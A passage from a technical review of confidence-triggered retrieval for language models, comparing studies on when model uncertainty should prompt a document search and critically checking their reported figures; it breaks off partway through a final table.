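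Sometimes a model is uncertain because the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, quote a real search query: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be "anagram" or "dyslexia", depending on what the person meant. A model that splits its probability between them will appear uncertain, although either answer could be right. Retrieving documents about anagrams and dyslexia won't settle which meaning was intended, so the obvious remedy is to ask the person.

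Ambiguous questions are common. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that over half of the natural queries behind one of their datasets are ambiguous, as are about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, which is supposed to have clear answers. Across six uncertainty scores, they found that uncertainty predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, where the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was low or high. Adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction, but ordinary uncertainty scores detect ambiguity poorly. For Llama-3.1-8B, these scores identified ambiguous queries with an AUROC of only about 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for classifiers that use the model's internal states.

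Other questions can't be settled by any page because the evidence is divided. Staliūnaitė and colleagues include one that asks whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, for which both "yes" and "no" have support. If a model becomes less certain after reading about the collapse of Roman institutions and the achievements of the Islamic world, retrieval has probably helped, but a trigger that requires certainty might keep searching.

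A model may also be unsure because a question requires hard reasoning. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that retrieval helped with factual questions but did little for grade-school mathematics. A maths problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, and the retrieved text was often a distraction. For a factual question, one retrieved fact could be enough. One model, answering from memory, dated the election of the first Australian prime minister to 1977, but gave the correct year, 1901, after retrieval. A trigger based only on confidence would start a search whether the model was unsure about a maths problem or a date.

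Suppose that, among the 1,000 questions, 100 of the 250 unconfident errors come from ambiguity or faulty reasoning, and that retrieval fixes none of these but still fixes half of all the other errors. With the trigger, the system then gets 670 answers right instead of 720. If it always retrieves, it gets 720 right instead of 770. A system that could recognize those 100 questions would still get 670 right, but with only 250 lookups. Instead of retrieving for those 100, it could ask the user what they meant or let the model reason for longer.

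A system can also compare the model's uncertainty before and after reading the documents. Dado and colleagues tested whether a fall in uncertainty indicates that retrieval has helped. In most of their tests the correlation with the actual benefit was between 0.35 and 0.55, but for Llama-3.1-8B it sometimes depended heavily on how they scored the answers. On HotpotQA with keyword search, it was 0.42 by one measure of quality and 0.01 by another. Lin and colleagues give a reason for caution, which is that standard uncertainty scores may fail to rise when the documents contradict the answer. In any case, this comparison requires the search to have taken place already, so it can help choose between two answers but can't save a lookup. (Predictors trained specifically to estimate the benefit did better.)

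### BeyondUncertainty, a test of stated confidence

The most direct evidence on whether confidence identifies useful lookups comes from an experiment by Sah and colleagues, who call their retrieval trigger BeyondUncertainty. In July 2026 they put 3,000 test questions, 500 from each of six collections, to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The service they used identified the models as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

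The system decided once per question whether to retrieve, based on the model's stated confidence. Sah and colleagues chose the thresholds using a separate set of questions and then fixed them at 1.0 for the OpenAI and Google models and 0.9 for Anthropic's. At a threshold of 1.0, the system searched unless the model reported 100% confidence. The passages came from small collections of 6,299 to 17,687 documents, built from the material that accompanies the questions, so finding the right page was easier than on the open web.

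They scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra Australia" scores 0.67 because it contains the right word and one extra. The retrieval benefit is the change in F1.

Retrieval had a positive benefit in 35.4% of the cases with a readable confidence. Stated confidence predicted which cases these were slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.628. Confidence was more closely related to the quality of the final answer (rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.31, depending on the model) than to the benefit of retrieval (0.13 to 0.17). This difference would be expected if documents can't fix some likely errors. However, benefit is also harder to predict because it is the difference between two scores, which is noisier than a single score.

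| Policy | Average F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 529 |
| Matched random retrieval | 0.459 | 1,037 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 1,202 |
| BeyondUncertainty | 0.483 | 1,540 |
| Better of the two answers, chosen afterwards | 0.523 | 1,055 |

The trigger beat matched random retrieval by 0.024 and scored higher in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. It also beat always retrieving by 0.016 on average. On trivia questions, the Google and Anthropic models did slightly worse when they always retrieved than when they answered from memory, and the trigger scored higher than both policies.

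The evidence that the trigger beats always retrieving is much weaker than it looks from the averages. After Sah and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the difference was significant in only 3 of the 18 combinations, with two favoring the trigger and one favoring always retrieving.

A bigger problem is that the OpenAI model was almost never 100% sure, so the system retrieved for at least 95.8% of its questions in every collection. Its gains over always retrieving can therefore hardly have come from choosing well when to retrieve. In one collection of multi-step questions, it retrieved every time and still scored 0.015 higher than always retrieving. On Natural Questions, one of its two significant wins, it gained 0.034 while skipping retrieval for about 6 of 500 questions. Even if all six answers had gone from completely wrong to completely right, the average score would have risen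 by only 0.012.

Much of the OpenAI gain must therefore come from something other than selection. Sah and colleagues could not switch off random sampling in the OpenAI service, so two runs of the same question could give different answers. They also acknowledge that the trigger used a different sequence of calls from the policies it was compared with. Averaged over the six collections, the OpenAI model gained 0.016 over always retrieving, the same as the average for all three models, so an advantage of that size is clearly possible with almost no selection.

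The comparison with random retrieval has the same weakness, because Sah and colleagues assembled the random policy from stored answers but ran the trigger afresh. Their offline calculation avoids this by using the trigger's choices to select from the same stored answers. The Google model is the most informative case, because its confidence varied enough to matter. Choosing by confidence gave it an F1 of 0.500 while retrieving for 62.6% of questions. Always retrieving scored the same 0.500, averaged over the six collections, and random choice at the trigger's retrieval rates should score about 0.484. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the offline calculation leaves out cases where the stated confidence was unreadable. But they suggest that confidence helped to choose which questions to retrieve for, and that the benefit was fewer lookups at about the same quality.

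The trigger fetched 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving, but used 28.2% more tokens because every question needed a provisional answer first. Searching the local index in this experiment was free, so the trigger was the more expensive policy. If each search cost one cent, skipping about a fifth of them would save 0.21 cents per question. That would cover the 338 extra tokens if tokens cost less than about $6 per million on average.

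## How confidence triggers perform on general and specialist questions

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about confidence triggers, largely because they tested them on different kinds of questions. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?*, by Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, concludes that on general-knowledge questions, simple uncertainty scores work about as well as far more elaborate systems for deciding when to retrieve. A study by She and colleagues concludes that on specialist medical questions, such scores fail on the questions where retrieval helps most. Part of the disagreement arises because the two sets of questions differed in how much any trigger could have helped, however good its confidence score.

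### Thirty-five methods on six sets of questions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD mostly ask for single facts, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue require combining facts from several articles. The retrieved documents came from a keyword search of Wikipedia, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

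Of the 35 methods, 27 were uncertainty scores, such as token entropy, semantic entropy and the similarity of sampled answers. Each score controlled a trigger that searched at most once per question. The other eight were complete systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR, some of which search several times per question.

For each set, the table compares the best of the 27 scores with two fixed policies and an ideal policy that retrieves on exactly the questions the model gets wrong from memory.

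| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best uncertainty score | Searches per question, best score | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.512 | 0.81 | 0.608 |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.28 | 0.736 |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.96 | 0.360 |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.99 | 0.460 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 0.98 | 0.500 |
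| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.99 | 0.164 |

The trigger did best on TriviaQA, where retrieval hurt performance on average. It beat always retrieving by 5.2 points with 28% of the searches, and it also beat never retrieving. On the last four datasets in the table, the best score came from retrieving for at least 96% of the questions, so the trigger was hardly selective.

The table does not include random retrieval at the same rate as each trigger, but its expected accuracy can be calculated. If a random share r of the questions use retrieval, expected accuracy is the accuracy from memory plus r times the difference that always retrieving makes. On TriviaQA, retrieving for a random 28% of questions would give about 0.629, compared with 0.662 for the trigger. On Natural Questions, a score called lexical similarity reached 0.512 with 0.58 searches per question, compared with 0.475 for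 random retrieval. Confidence therefore helped identify useful lookups on these two datasets. On the other four, the advantage over random retrieval was at most six questions in 500.

These figures overstate how well the triggers work, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked the best of 27 scores separately for each set, after seeing the results. For each score, they also fitted five kinds of decision rule to training questions, from a plain threshold to a small neural network, and reported whichever gave the best answers. The median score is a fairer guide. With it, the system answered one more question correctly than with always retrieving on Natural Questions, and three more than with never retrieving on TriviaQA. A developer with the same training questions could have done almost as well by finding out whether always or never retrieving worked better and doing that for every question.

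The savings also look larger than they are. The reported number of model calls is one plus the number of searches, which evidently leaves out the extra answers that lexical similarity samples and compares for each question.

### Good answers from a trigger that does not discriminate

DRAGIN gave some of the most accurate answers in the comparison, although its trigger score barely distinguished between questions the model could answer from memory and those it couldn't. The AUROC values in the table measure how well each method's score made this distinction.

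| Method | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | 2WikiMultiHopQA accuracy | 2WikiMultiHopQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | 0.666 | 0.52 | 0.456 | 0.46 |
| SeaKR | 0.656 | 0.78 | 0.398 | 0.37 |
| FLARE | 0.648 | 0.57 | 0.424 | 0.62 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.650 | 0.72 | 0.378 | 0.68 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.646 | 0.74 | 0.376 | 0.63 |

DRAGIN's AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.58 across the six sets. In effect, it treated every question as needing retrieval. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the share of questions DRAGIN flagged even though the model could have answered them unaided equals the model's accuracy from memory on every set. DRAGIN searched two or three times per question, so its accuracy probably comes from the repeated searches and the way it writes queries.

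SeaKR's AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA was the highest of any method in the main comparison, but with the threshold from its original design it searched once for every question, so its good ranking saved no searches.

A system's final accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its trigger can detect when the model doesn't know the answer. Across all the methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.02. But the complete systems differ in many ways besides the trigger, such as how often they search. When the rest of the system was the same, as it was for the 27 uncertainty scores that all controlled the same single search, scores with higher AUROC did tend to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two rankings.

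The five scores that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied most closely had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.74, so confidence was an informative but weak signal. FLARE was weaker still, at 0.51 to 0.62. On Natural Questions, it made about two searches per question and answered 45.0% correctly, compared with 49.6% for searching once on every question.

### How much a trigger can gain

Even perfect discrimination would help little on some sets of questions. Dong and colleagues prove a limit that applies when lookups are free. Let R be the share of all questions whose answers retrieval corrects, and H the share whose answers it makes wrong.

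1. A perfect trigger gives a right answer whenever the model is right either with or without documents.
2. Its accuracy is therefore the accuracy from memory plus R. It is also the accuracy of always retrieving plus H.
3. Its lead over the better of the two fixed policies is therefore the smaller of R and H.

A trigger can do much better than both always retrieving and never retrieving only when retrieval often corrects wrong answers and often spoils correct ones. If retrieval rarely spoils an answer, always retrieving is nearly as good as a perfect trigger, and the same is true of never retrieving if retrieval rarely corrects an answer.

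On Natural Questions, figures from Moskvoretskii and colleagues imply that retrieval corrected the answers to 16.2% of questions and spoiled the answers to 11.2%. A perfect trigger would therefore beat always retrieving by 11.2 points. Even the best confidence score, chosen after the results were known, gained only 1.6 of those points. On TriviaQA, the best score chosen this way gained 2.6 of a possible 10.0 points.

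Dong and colleagues tested this limit with Qwen models in seven combinations of model, question set and document source, choosing thresholds on one group of questions and measuring accuracy on another. When each question came with a small pool of relevant passages, adding five passages turned only 2% to 4% of the answers from right to wrong. A trigger with a budget of one passage per question gained at most 1.1 points over the best policy that ignored confidence. With a full Wikipedia index, retrieval corrected 14.7% of the smaller model's TriviaQA answers and turned 13.2% from right to wrong, and the trigger gained up to 5.1 points.

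Confidence was more consistently useful when lookups were scarce. Dong and colleagues allowed at most one passage for every two questions on average, and compared retrieving for the questions the model was less confident about with the best policy that ignored confidence, which in the pools meant retrieving for a random half. The confidence trigger scored higher in all seven combinations, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. When they counted the time spent on provisional answers, the trigger still outperformed equally slow policies in only three combinations, all with the Wikipedia index.

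These results agree with those of Sah and colleagues, who tested their BeyondUncertainty trigger with newer commercial models on the six question sets that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used. The trigger usually beat matched random retrieval. On general questions, the mismatch between confidence and correctness leaves triggers far from perfect and often no better than always retrieving, but usually better than retrieving at random.

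### Thresholds on new kinds of question

Developers often have to choose a threshold before knowing what users will ask. To test how well decision rules transfer to other questions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted each rule to one question set and applied it to the other five. Compared with rules fitted to the set they were tested on, accuracy averaged over all the sets changed by between a 3.6% loss and a 0.8% gain, depending on which of the 27 scores was used. The researchers describe this as strong robustness.

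Even a small drop in score can erase a trigger's small advantage over always retrieving. On Natural Questions, lexical similarity scored 0.512, compared with 0.496 for always retrieving. When it used rules from the other datasets, its average fell to about 0.499. The method that had tied with it at 0.512 fell to 0.495, just below always retrieving.

The danger of using retrieval rules fitted on other datasets is clearer on TriviaQA. With such rules, the result for the best confidence measure there, the claim-conditioned probability of Fadeeva and colleagues, fell from 0.662 to about 0.617, below the 0.636 that the model scored from memory. All 27 measures averaged below 0.636 with these rules. This is probably because retrieval helps on most of the other datasets, so rules fitted there retrieve often, and the extra documents do harm on TriviaQA.

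Wang and colleagues report a similarly mild loss when a threshold is reused on other datasets. A threshold tuned on Natural Questions often came within a few points of one tuned specifically for TriviaQA or for PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things. But with the model Qwen2.5-7B, their best reported trigger beat never retrieving by only 1.4 points on TriviaQA and 3.0 on PopQA, so losing a few points could cancel the benefit.

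Some leads of this size may not come from retrieval. One trigger that Wang and colleagues tested scored 1.0 point higher on TriviaQA than never retrieving, but it retrieved for only 0.6% of the questions, so retrieval could have added at most 0.6 points.

Typical scores can also differ greatly between question sets. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that uses a score to decide when it has enough evidence to answer. The median score varied by 0.352 across six question sets. Some variation is appropriate, since harder questions should get lower scores, but a fixed threshold could accept most answers on one set and almost none on another.

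*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for deciding when a model should decline to answer. It sets a threshold to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit. In an extreme case, a threshold set on Natural Questions accepted no TriviaQA answers. A retrieval trigger with that threshold would search for every TriviaQA question. The method still accepted nothing when it also used sample questions from TriviaQA, so the error limit may have contributed as much as the change of questions.

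Choosing a threshold takes a fair number of sample questions, even when the subject doesn't change. When Dong and colleagues used 120 questions to choose a threshold, accuracy was 1.4 to 3.7 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 960 questions, the difference was at most 0.8 points.

### A test on medical questions

She and colleagues tested what happens when questions get harder by giving Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets. MedQA has four-option questions from US medical licensing exams. The medical part of MMLU-Pro covers broader health and biology topics, with three to ten options per question. MedXpertQA tests specialist knowledge and reasoning, with ten options per question.

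The system retrieved five documents at a time from a collection of 10,000 taken from MedQA's training set. The collection matched only the first of the three question sets. The main confidence signal was the margin between the top two options.

| Question set | From memory | Always retrieve | Change | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 0.891 |
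| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 0.506 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on the two easier question sets, where retrieval made little difference, but did no better than chance on the specialist set, where retrieval helped a lot. The researchers call this a paradox and recommend always retrieving in any medical field where nobody has checked the confidence scores.

They then tried other signals on 200 of the specialist questions. The AUROC was 0.394 for the highest option probability, 0.391 for the margin, 0.390 for the entropy, and 0.391 for the model's rating of its own certainty on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement among five sampled answers did best, at 0.522, but the model often repeated the same wrong answer in every sample.

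### Why the corrections failed

She and colleagues also tried to correct the margin on the specialist questions, using methods designed for models that face unfamiliar data. They refer to five correction strategies, but one of the rows in their results is the uncorrected margin. The other four work as follows.

- Inversion reverses the scores, so that the least confident answers become the most confident.
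- Rank correction replaces each score with its position in the ranking, then stretches the ranks along an S-shaped curve.
- Density-ratio weighting trains a classifier to tell MedQA questions from specialist ones, and gives more weight to confidence on questions that resemble MedQA.
- A combined method, which they call difficulty-aware calibration correction, mixes the weighting with the rank correction.

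The combined method had the highest AUROC on MedXpertQA, 0.507, compared with 0.506 before any correction. Inversion and rank correction could not have raised it. Inversion turns an AUROC of 0.506 into 1 − 0.506 = 0.494, which matches the measured value. Rank correction keeps the order of the scores, so it left AUROC unchanged on all three sets.

Density-ratio weighting can change the order of the questions, so its failure is more informative. Its AUROC was 0.503 on the specialist questions, and on MMLU-Pro it lowered the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.160. The classifier detects questions that are unlike MedQA, but nearly all the specialist questions are, so this doesn't identify the ones the model gets wrong. The failed corrections show that the margin contained almost no usable ranking of the specialist questions, though another signal might still provide one.

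### What a perfect trigger could have gained

On the specialist questions, 426 of the 500 answers from memory were wrong. According to She and colleagues, retrieval corrected 66 wrong answers and made 13 correct ones wrong. Retrieving only for the wrong answers would therefore raise accuracy from 14.8% to about 28%, compared with 26% for always retrieving. That would still take 426 lookups, so even a trigger with a flawless confidence score would have been much like always retrieving.

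A perfect ranking would not have helped much with fewer lookups either. If the system retrieved for only half of the 500 questions, and the fixable errors were spread evenly among the wrong answers, choosing questions at random would bring accuracy to about 20%. A perfect ranking would use all 250 lookups on questions the model had answered wrongly, and accuracy would be between 22% and 23%. The difference is small because most of the questions chosen at random would also be ones the model had answered wrongly.

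The break-even rule for retrieval supports the same conclusion. Retrieval corrected about 15% of the wrong answers and made about 18% of the right ones wrong. Skipping a free lookup therefore makes sense only for a group of questions that the model gets right at least 47% of the time. A model that is right on 14.8% of questions overall will have few such groups.

Luck also limits how high the AUROC could have been. With ten options, random guessing gets 10% right. If the model could answer about 5% of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest at random, it would score about 14.8%, and nearly two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky. A confidence score can't reliably rank lucky guesses above unlucky ones, so the AUROC would be only about 0.68 even if every other answer ranked above every guess. Models don't guess quite so evenly, but the calculation suggests that 0.506 is closer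 to the attainable maximum than it appears.

The "paradox" is therefore partly due to how hard the questions are. When questions are very hard, the model makes more errors for retrieval to correct, and a larger share of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Both would happen even if the model judged its own knowledge well.

The practical advice holds despite this criticism. She and colleagues tried every threshold in steps of 0.05, and the best one on the specialist questions was 1.0, which retrieves every time. Always retrieving gained 11.2 points on those questions and lost 1.4 on MMLU-Pro, so it is the safer default when the kind of question isn't known in advance. If each search costs one cent, ignoring tokens and delay, always retrieving is worth the money on the specialist questions when each additional right answer is worth more than about nine cents, as it surely is in medicine.

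How a trigger would perform on a mix of easy and hard questions is less clear. An AUROC of 0.5 within the specialist set doesn't show whether the model is less confident on specialist questions than on exam questions. Suppose 80% of the specialist questions and 20% of the exam questions fell below the threshold. Even if confidence were random within each set, the trigger would gain about 9 of the 11.2 points on the specialist questions and skip most lookups on the exam questions. She and colleagues do not report how confidence levels compare across the sets, or how accurate a trigger would be on the two easier sets.

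### Inconsistencies in the medical results

Some of the numbers that She and colleagues report do not fit together. Subtracting the spoiled answers from the corrected ones should give the change in accuracy:

| Question set | Corrected | Spoiled | Change implied on 500 questions | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 23 | 17 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 11 | 13 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
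| MedXpertQA | 66 | 13 | +10.6 | +11.2 |

The benefit on specialist questions is large either way, but the small effects on the easier sets are uncertain. Adding the 13 spoiled answers back to the 26.0% for always retrieving also changes the estimate for a perfect trigger slightly, from 28% to 28.6%.

The AUROC values vary too. For the margin on MedXpertQA, She and colleagues give 0.506 in their main results, 0.45 in a comparison of three signals and 0.391 for the sample of 200. For MMLU-Pro they give both 0.891 and 0.83. An AUROC estimated from 200 questions with around 30 right answers can easily be off by 0.1, which might explain the lowest figure. The MedXpertQA values support the claim that confidence was useless on the specialist set, but not the stronger claim that high confidence was a sign of a wrong answer.

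The comparison with random retrieval is also hard to interpret. Random retrieval scored 19.4% on the 200 questions. The triggers scored 17.5% with each of four signals, about four questions fewer, and 19.0% with the self-rating, about one question fewer. She and colleagues do not say how many questions each policy retrieved for. The triggers can't have used the best threshold, since one that triggered retrieval on every question would have scored 27.0%. The near-chance AUROC is better evidence that the trigger would do no better than random choice.

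### Five larger models

She and colleagues repeated the test with five much larger models, using 200 questions per set and each model's rating of its own certainty.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA AUROC | MMLU-Pro AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 0.649 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 0.627 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
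| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 0.674 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 0.485 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 0.529 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

This is better evidence of poor self-knowledge than the main experiment, because luck explains much less of it. By the same calculation as before, the highest attainable AUROC on MedXpertQA is at least 0.87 for each of these models. Only Qwen3.7-Plus was clearly better than chance, and its AUROC of 0.614 was close to what triggers achieve on general questions. A larger model with more right answers gives a trigger more of them to identify, but these models' confidence ratings hardly distinguished them from wrong answers.

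The results fit the supposed paradox less well. For three of the models, confidence was informative on MedQA and much less so on the specialist questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, confidence was about as uninformative on the easy sets as on the specialist questions. She and colleagues also do not report the five models' accuracy with retrieval, so the results do not show that confidence fails where retrieval helps most.

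The AUROC values for the easy sets are also very imprecise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 96.0% of 200 MedQA questions right, so its AUROC of 0.542 depends on the confidence it gave to just eight wrong answers. GLM-5.1's AUROC of 0.842 depends on ten wrong answers. With eight wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true value could well be 0.7. The specialist results are based on far more wrong answers and have a standard error of about 0.04.

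A rating on a five-point scale is also a crude signal. If a model gives most of its answers a 4 or a 5, most pairs of answers are tied, which pulls the AUROC toward 0.5. These models' token probabilities might have worked better, but She and colleagues could not get them from the service they used.

### Facts that change

Facts that have changed since training are another hard case for confidence triggers. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, built 3,511 questions about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns a company. They used dated Wikidata records to identify which answers had changed after each model's training data ended. When they asked Llama-2-7B who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique.

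One study tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters. It used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, so that the year in a question wouldn't give the answer away. Measures of uncertainty, consistency and correctness were almost useless for telling changed facts from unchanged ones, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. Of the outdated answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff, 31% had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

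A confidence trigger can catch some outdated answers even if its AUROC for changed facts is near 0.5. Models can be unsure of a fact whether or not it has changed, and they can be wrong about facts that haven't. Elbadry and colleagues therefore also simulated a system that checks the 20% of questions with the highest scores. Choosing questions at random would find about 20% of the outdated answers, while choosing them by the entropy of the answer's first token found 45%. In a separate simulation that counted differently, no confidence signal found more than 34%.

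Choosing which answers to check by confidence beat random choice even on these questions, but it left more than half of the outdated answers unchecked. A classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained to recognize changed facts from the model's internal states found 63% of the outdated answers in the first simulation. Both figures assume that every check returns the right answer, so checks with a real search engine would correct fewer of the outdated answers that either method found.

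## Whether better confidence estimates repair the trigger

A confidence trigger can fail because its threshold is badly placed, because it too often scores wrong answers above right ones, or because a lookup would not fix the errors it flags. Researchers have tried rescaling the score, training the model to report better confidence, and remeasuring confidence after each lookup. Rescaling addresses only the threshold. Training can also improve the ranking, as can remeasuring if the new score reflects the content of the retrieved documents. None of them estimates what the next lookup would add.

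### Rescaling the score

In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) tested rescaling alone by replaying stored answers from Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B to questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

1. For each question, Chhikara prepared three batches of passages that mixed supporting passages with distractors.
2. The model answered four times, with no passages and then after each batch, and stated its confidence each time.
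3. On a separate set of 4,910 questions, Chhikara fitted an order-preserving correction that turned the confidence stated before retrieval into an accurate probability.
4. A simulated trigger went through the stored answers twice, once with the raw scores and once with the corrected ones. It returned an answer as soon as the score reached 0.7, and otherwise made another lookup. If the score was still below 0.7 after three lookups, it returned no answer.

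Both runs used the same answers and passages, so any difference in results comes from the scores. Each cell below gives the result with raw scores, then with corrected ones.

| Model and questions | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Overall accuracy | Lookups per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 100% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 42.1% → 46.3% | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| GPT-OSS, HotpotQA | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 70.7% → 78.7% | 0.44 → 1.43 |
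| Qwen, HotpotQA | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 15.9% → 3.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS, MuSiQue | 91.4% → 36.0% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 45.6% → 28.9% | 1.16 → 2.59 |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | 95.4% → 65.3% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 41.7% → 38.8% | 1.10 → 2.14 |

Accuracy among the returned answers rose in all six cases, by 15.8 to 41.0 points. Overall accuracy, which counts every question, rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA but fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue.

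Correcting Mistral's confidence scores made its answers much more reliable but left it with fewer correct ones. With raw scores, it answered 603 of the 605 MuSiQue questions and got 96 right. With corrected scores, it answered only 44 and got 20 right. Chhikara gave no credit for the 561 questions the model declined to answer.

The fall on MuSiQue therefore depends heavily on that scoring rule. Mistral got 54.9% of the MuSiQue questions right after three lookups, and the trigger made all three lookups for every question it declined. If Mistral had returned its last answer instead of declining, it would have got at least 51% of the questions right with corrected confidence scores, compared with 15.9% with raw ones. The same calculation gives GPT-OSS at least 54.6%, up from 45.6%. Qwen's figures are compatible with either a gain or a loss.

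Declining to answer can also be useful. With corrected scores, Mistral gave 24 wrong answers instead of 507, but it also gave 76 fewer right answers. If a wrong answer does at least a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good, the reduction in wrong answers outweighs the loss of right ones, not counting the extra lookups.

Chhikara applied one order-preserving correction to every score, so a higher threshold on the raw scores would have produced the same answers and lookups. The results in effect compare two thresholds, and the raw 0.7 was far too low for models this overconfident. Dong and colleagues found that an order-preserving correction changed none of their decisions when they had already tuned the threshold on sample questions. Rescaling is still useful to a developer who wants 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of being right, but it can't fix a score that ranks answers at random, such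 as the margin that She and colleagues tried to correct on specialist medical questions.

Even with a better threshold, the trigger did not beat simple policies in Chhikara's test. Three lookups for every question gave the highest overall accuracy in all six cases. Over the two question sets together, a single lookup for every question was more accurate than the corrected trigger for Mistral and GPT-OSS, and used fewer lookups. The trigger compared well only for Qwen, where it was 2.4 points more accurate than two lookups for every question and used 0.42 fewer lookups. The declined questions count against the trigger here too.

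### Prompts against overconfidence

Some researchers have tried to reduce overconfidence with prompts alone, without training the model. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, asked models to say whether they were certain of each answer, and retrieved only when they were not. One prompt threatened punishment for being certain and wrong. Another challenged the model's answer after it had given it. Their counts for Llama 2 on Natural Questions imply the following:

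| Prompt | Confidently wrong, share of all questions | Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55% | 22% | 5% | 0.58 |
| Threat of punishment | 18% | 76% | 45% | 0.66 |
| Challenge | 2% | 98% | 97% | 0.50 |

The challenge nearly eliminated confidently wrong answers, but only by lowering the model's confidence in almost all its answers, so a trigger that used it would retrieve for 97% of questions. The threat improved the ranking but lowered the model's accuracy from 29.9% to 22.8%. A fall in overconfidence is therefore poor evidence of a better trigger unless the model remains confident in its right answers.

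Ni and colleagues also asked for an explanation along with the answer. Combined with the threat, this let ChatGPT reach 33.6% accuracy on a sample of HotpotQA questions while retrieving for 40.6% of them. Its accuracy was 23.8% when it always retrieved with the plain setup. The new prompt raised accuracy without any retrieval from 24.0% to 32.6%, so most of the lead did not come from choosing well when to retrieve.

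Ni and colleagues gave three models passages that contained the right answer, and versions of the same passages with the answer replaced by "Tom". The more certain a model was, the less it relied on either version. Wu found much the same with later models. This limits what a better confidence score can achieve, because the extra errors it sends to retrieval are ones the model made confidently, and documents may be least likely to correct those.

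### Supervised training

Xie and colleagues also tried supervised training and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, using the same data as for preference training. The data included the model's own answers, labeled right or wrong. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the labels, while reinforcement learning rewards it for a correct output. On trivia questions, all three methods raised the AUROC, to 0.908 with supervised training, 0.869 with reinforcement learning and 0.851 with preference training. Averaged over seven tasks, only supervised training clearly helped, raising the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning left the average almost unchanged at 0.809, and preference training lowered it to 0.785.

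To illustrate their explanation, suppose the model evaluates a group of answers, 70% of which are right, and outputs "Yes, correct" with probability p.

- Supervised training minimizes −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, the true rate.
- Reinforcement learning with one point for each correct verdict maximizes 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1.

The reward therefore pushes the model toward certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. This bunches the scores near 0 and 1, as happened with the original Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

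Xie and colleagues then used the confidence scores to trigger retrieval on TriviaQA. The last column of this table gives the expected gain from the same number of lookups on randomly chosen questions.

| Model | Threshold | Lookups | Gain over memory, points | Random lookups, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
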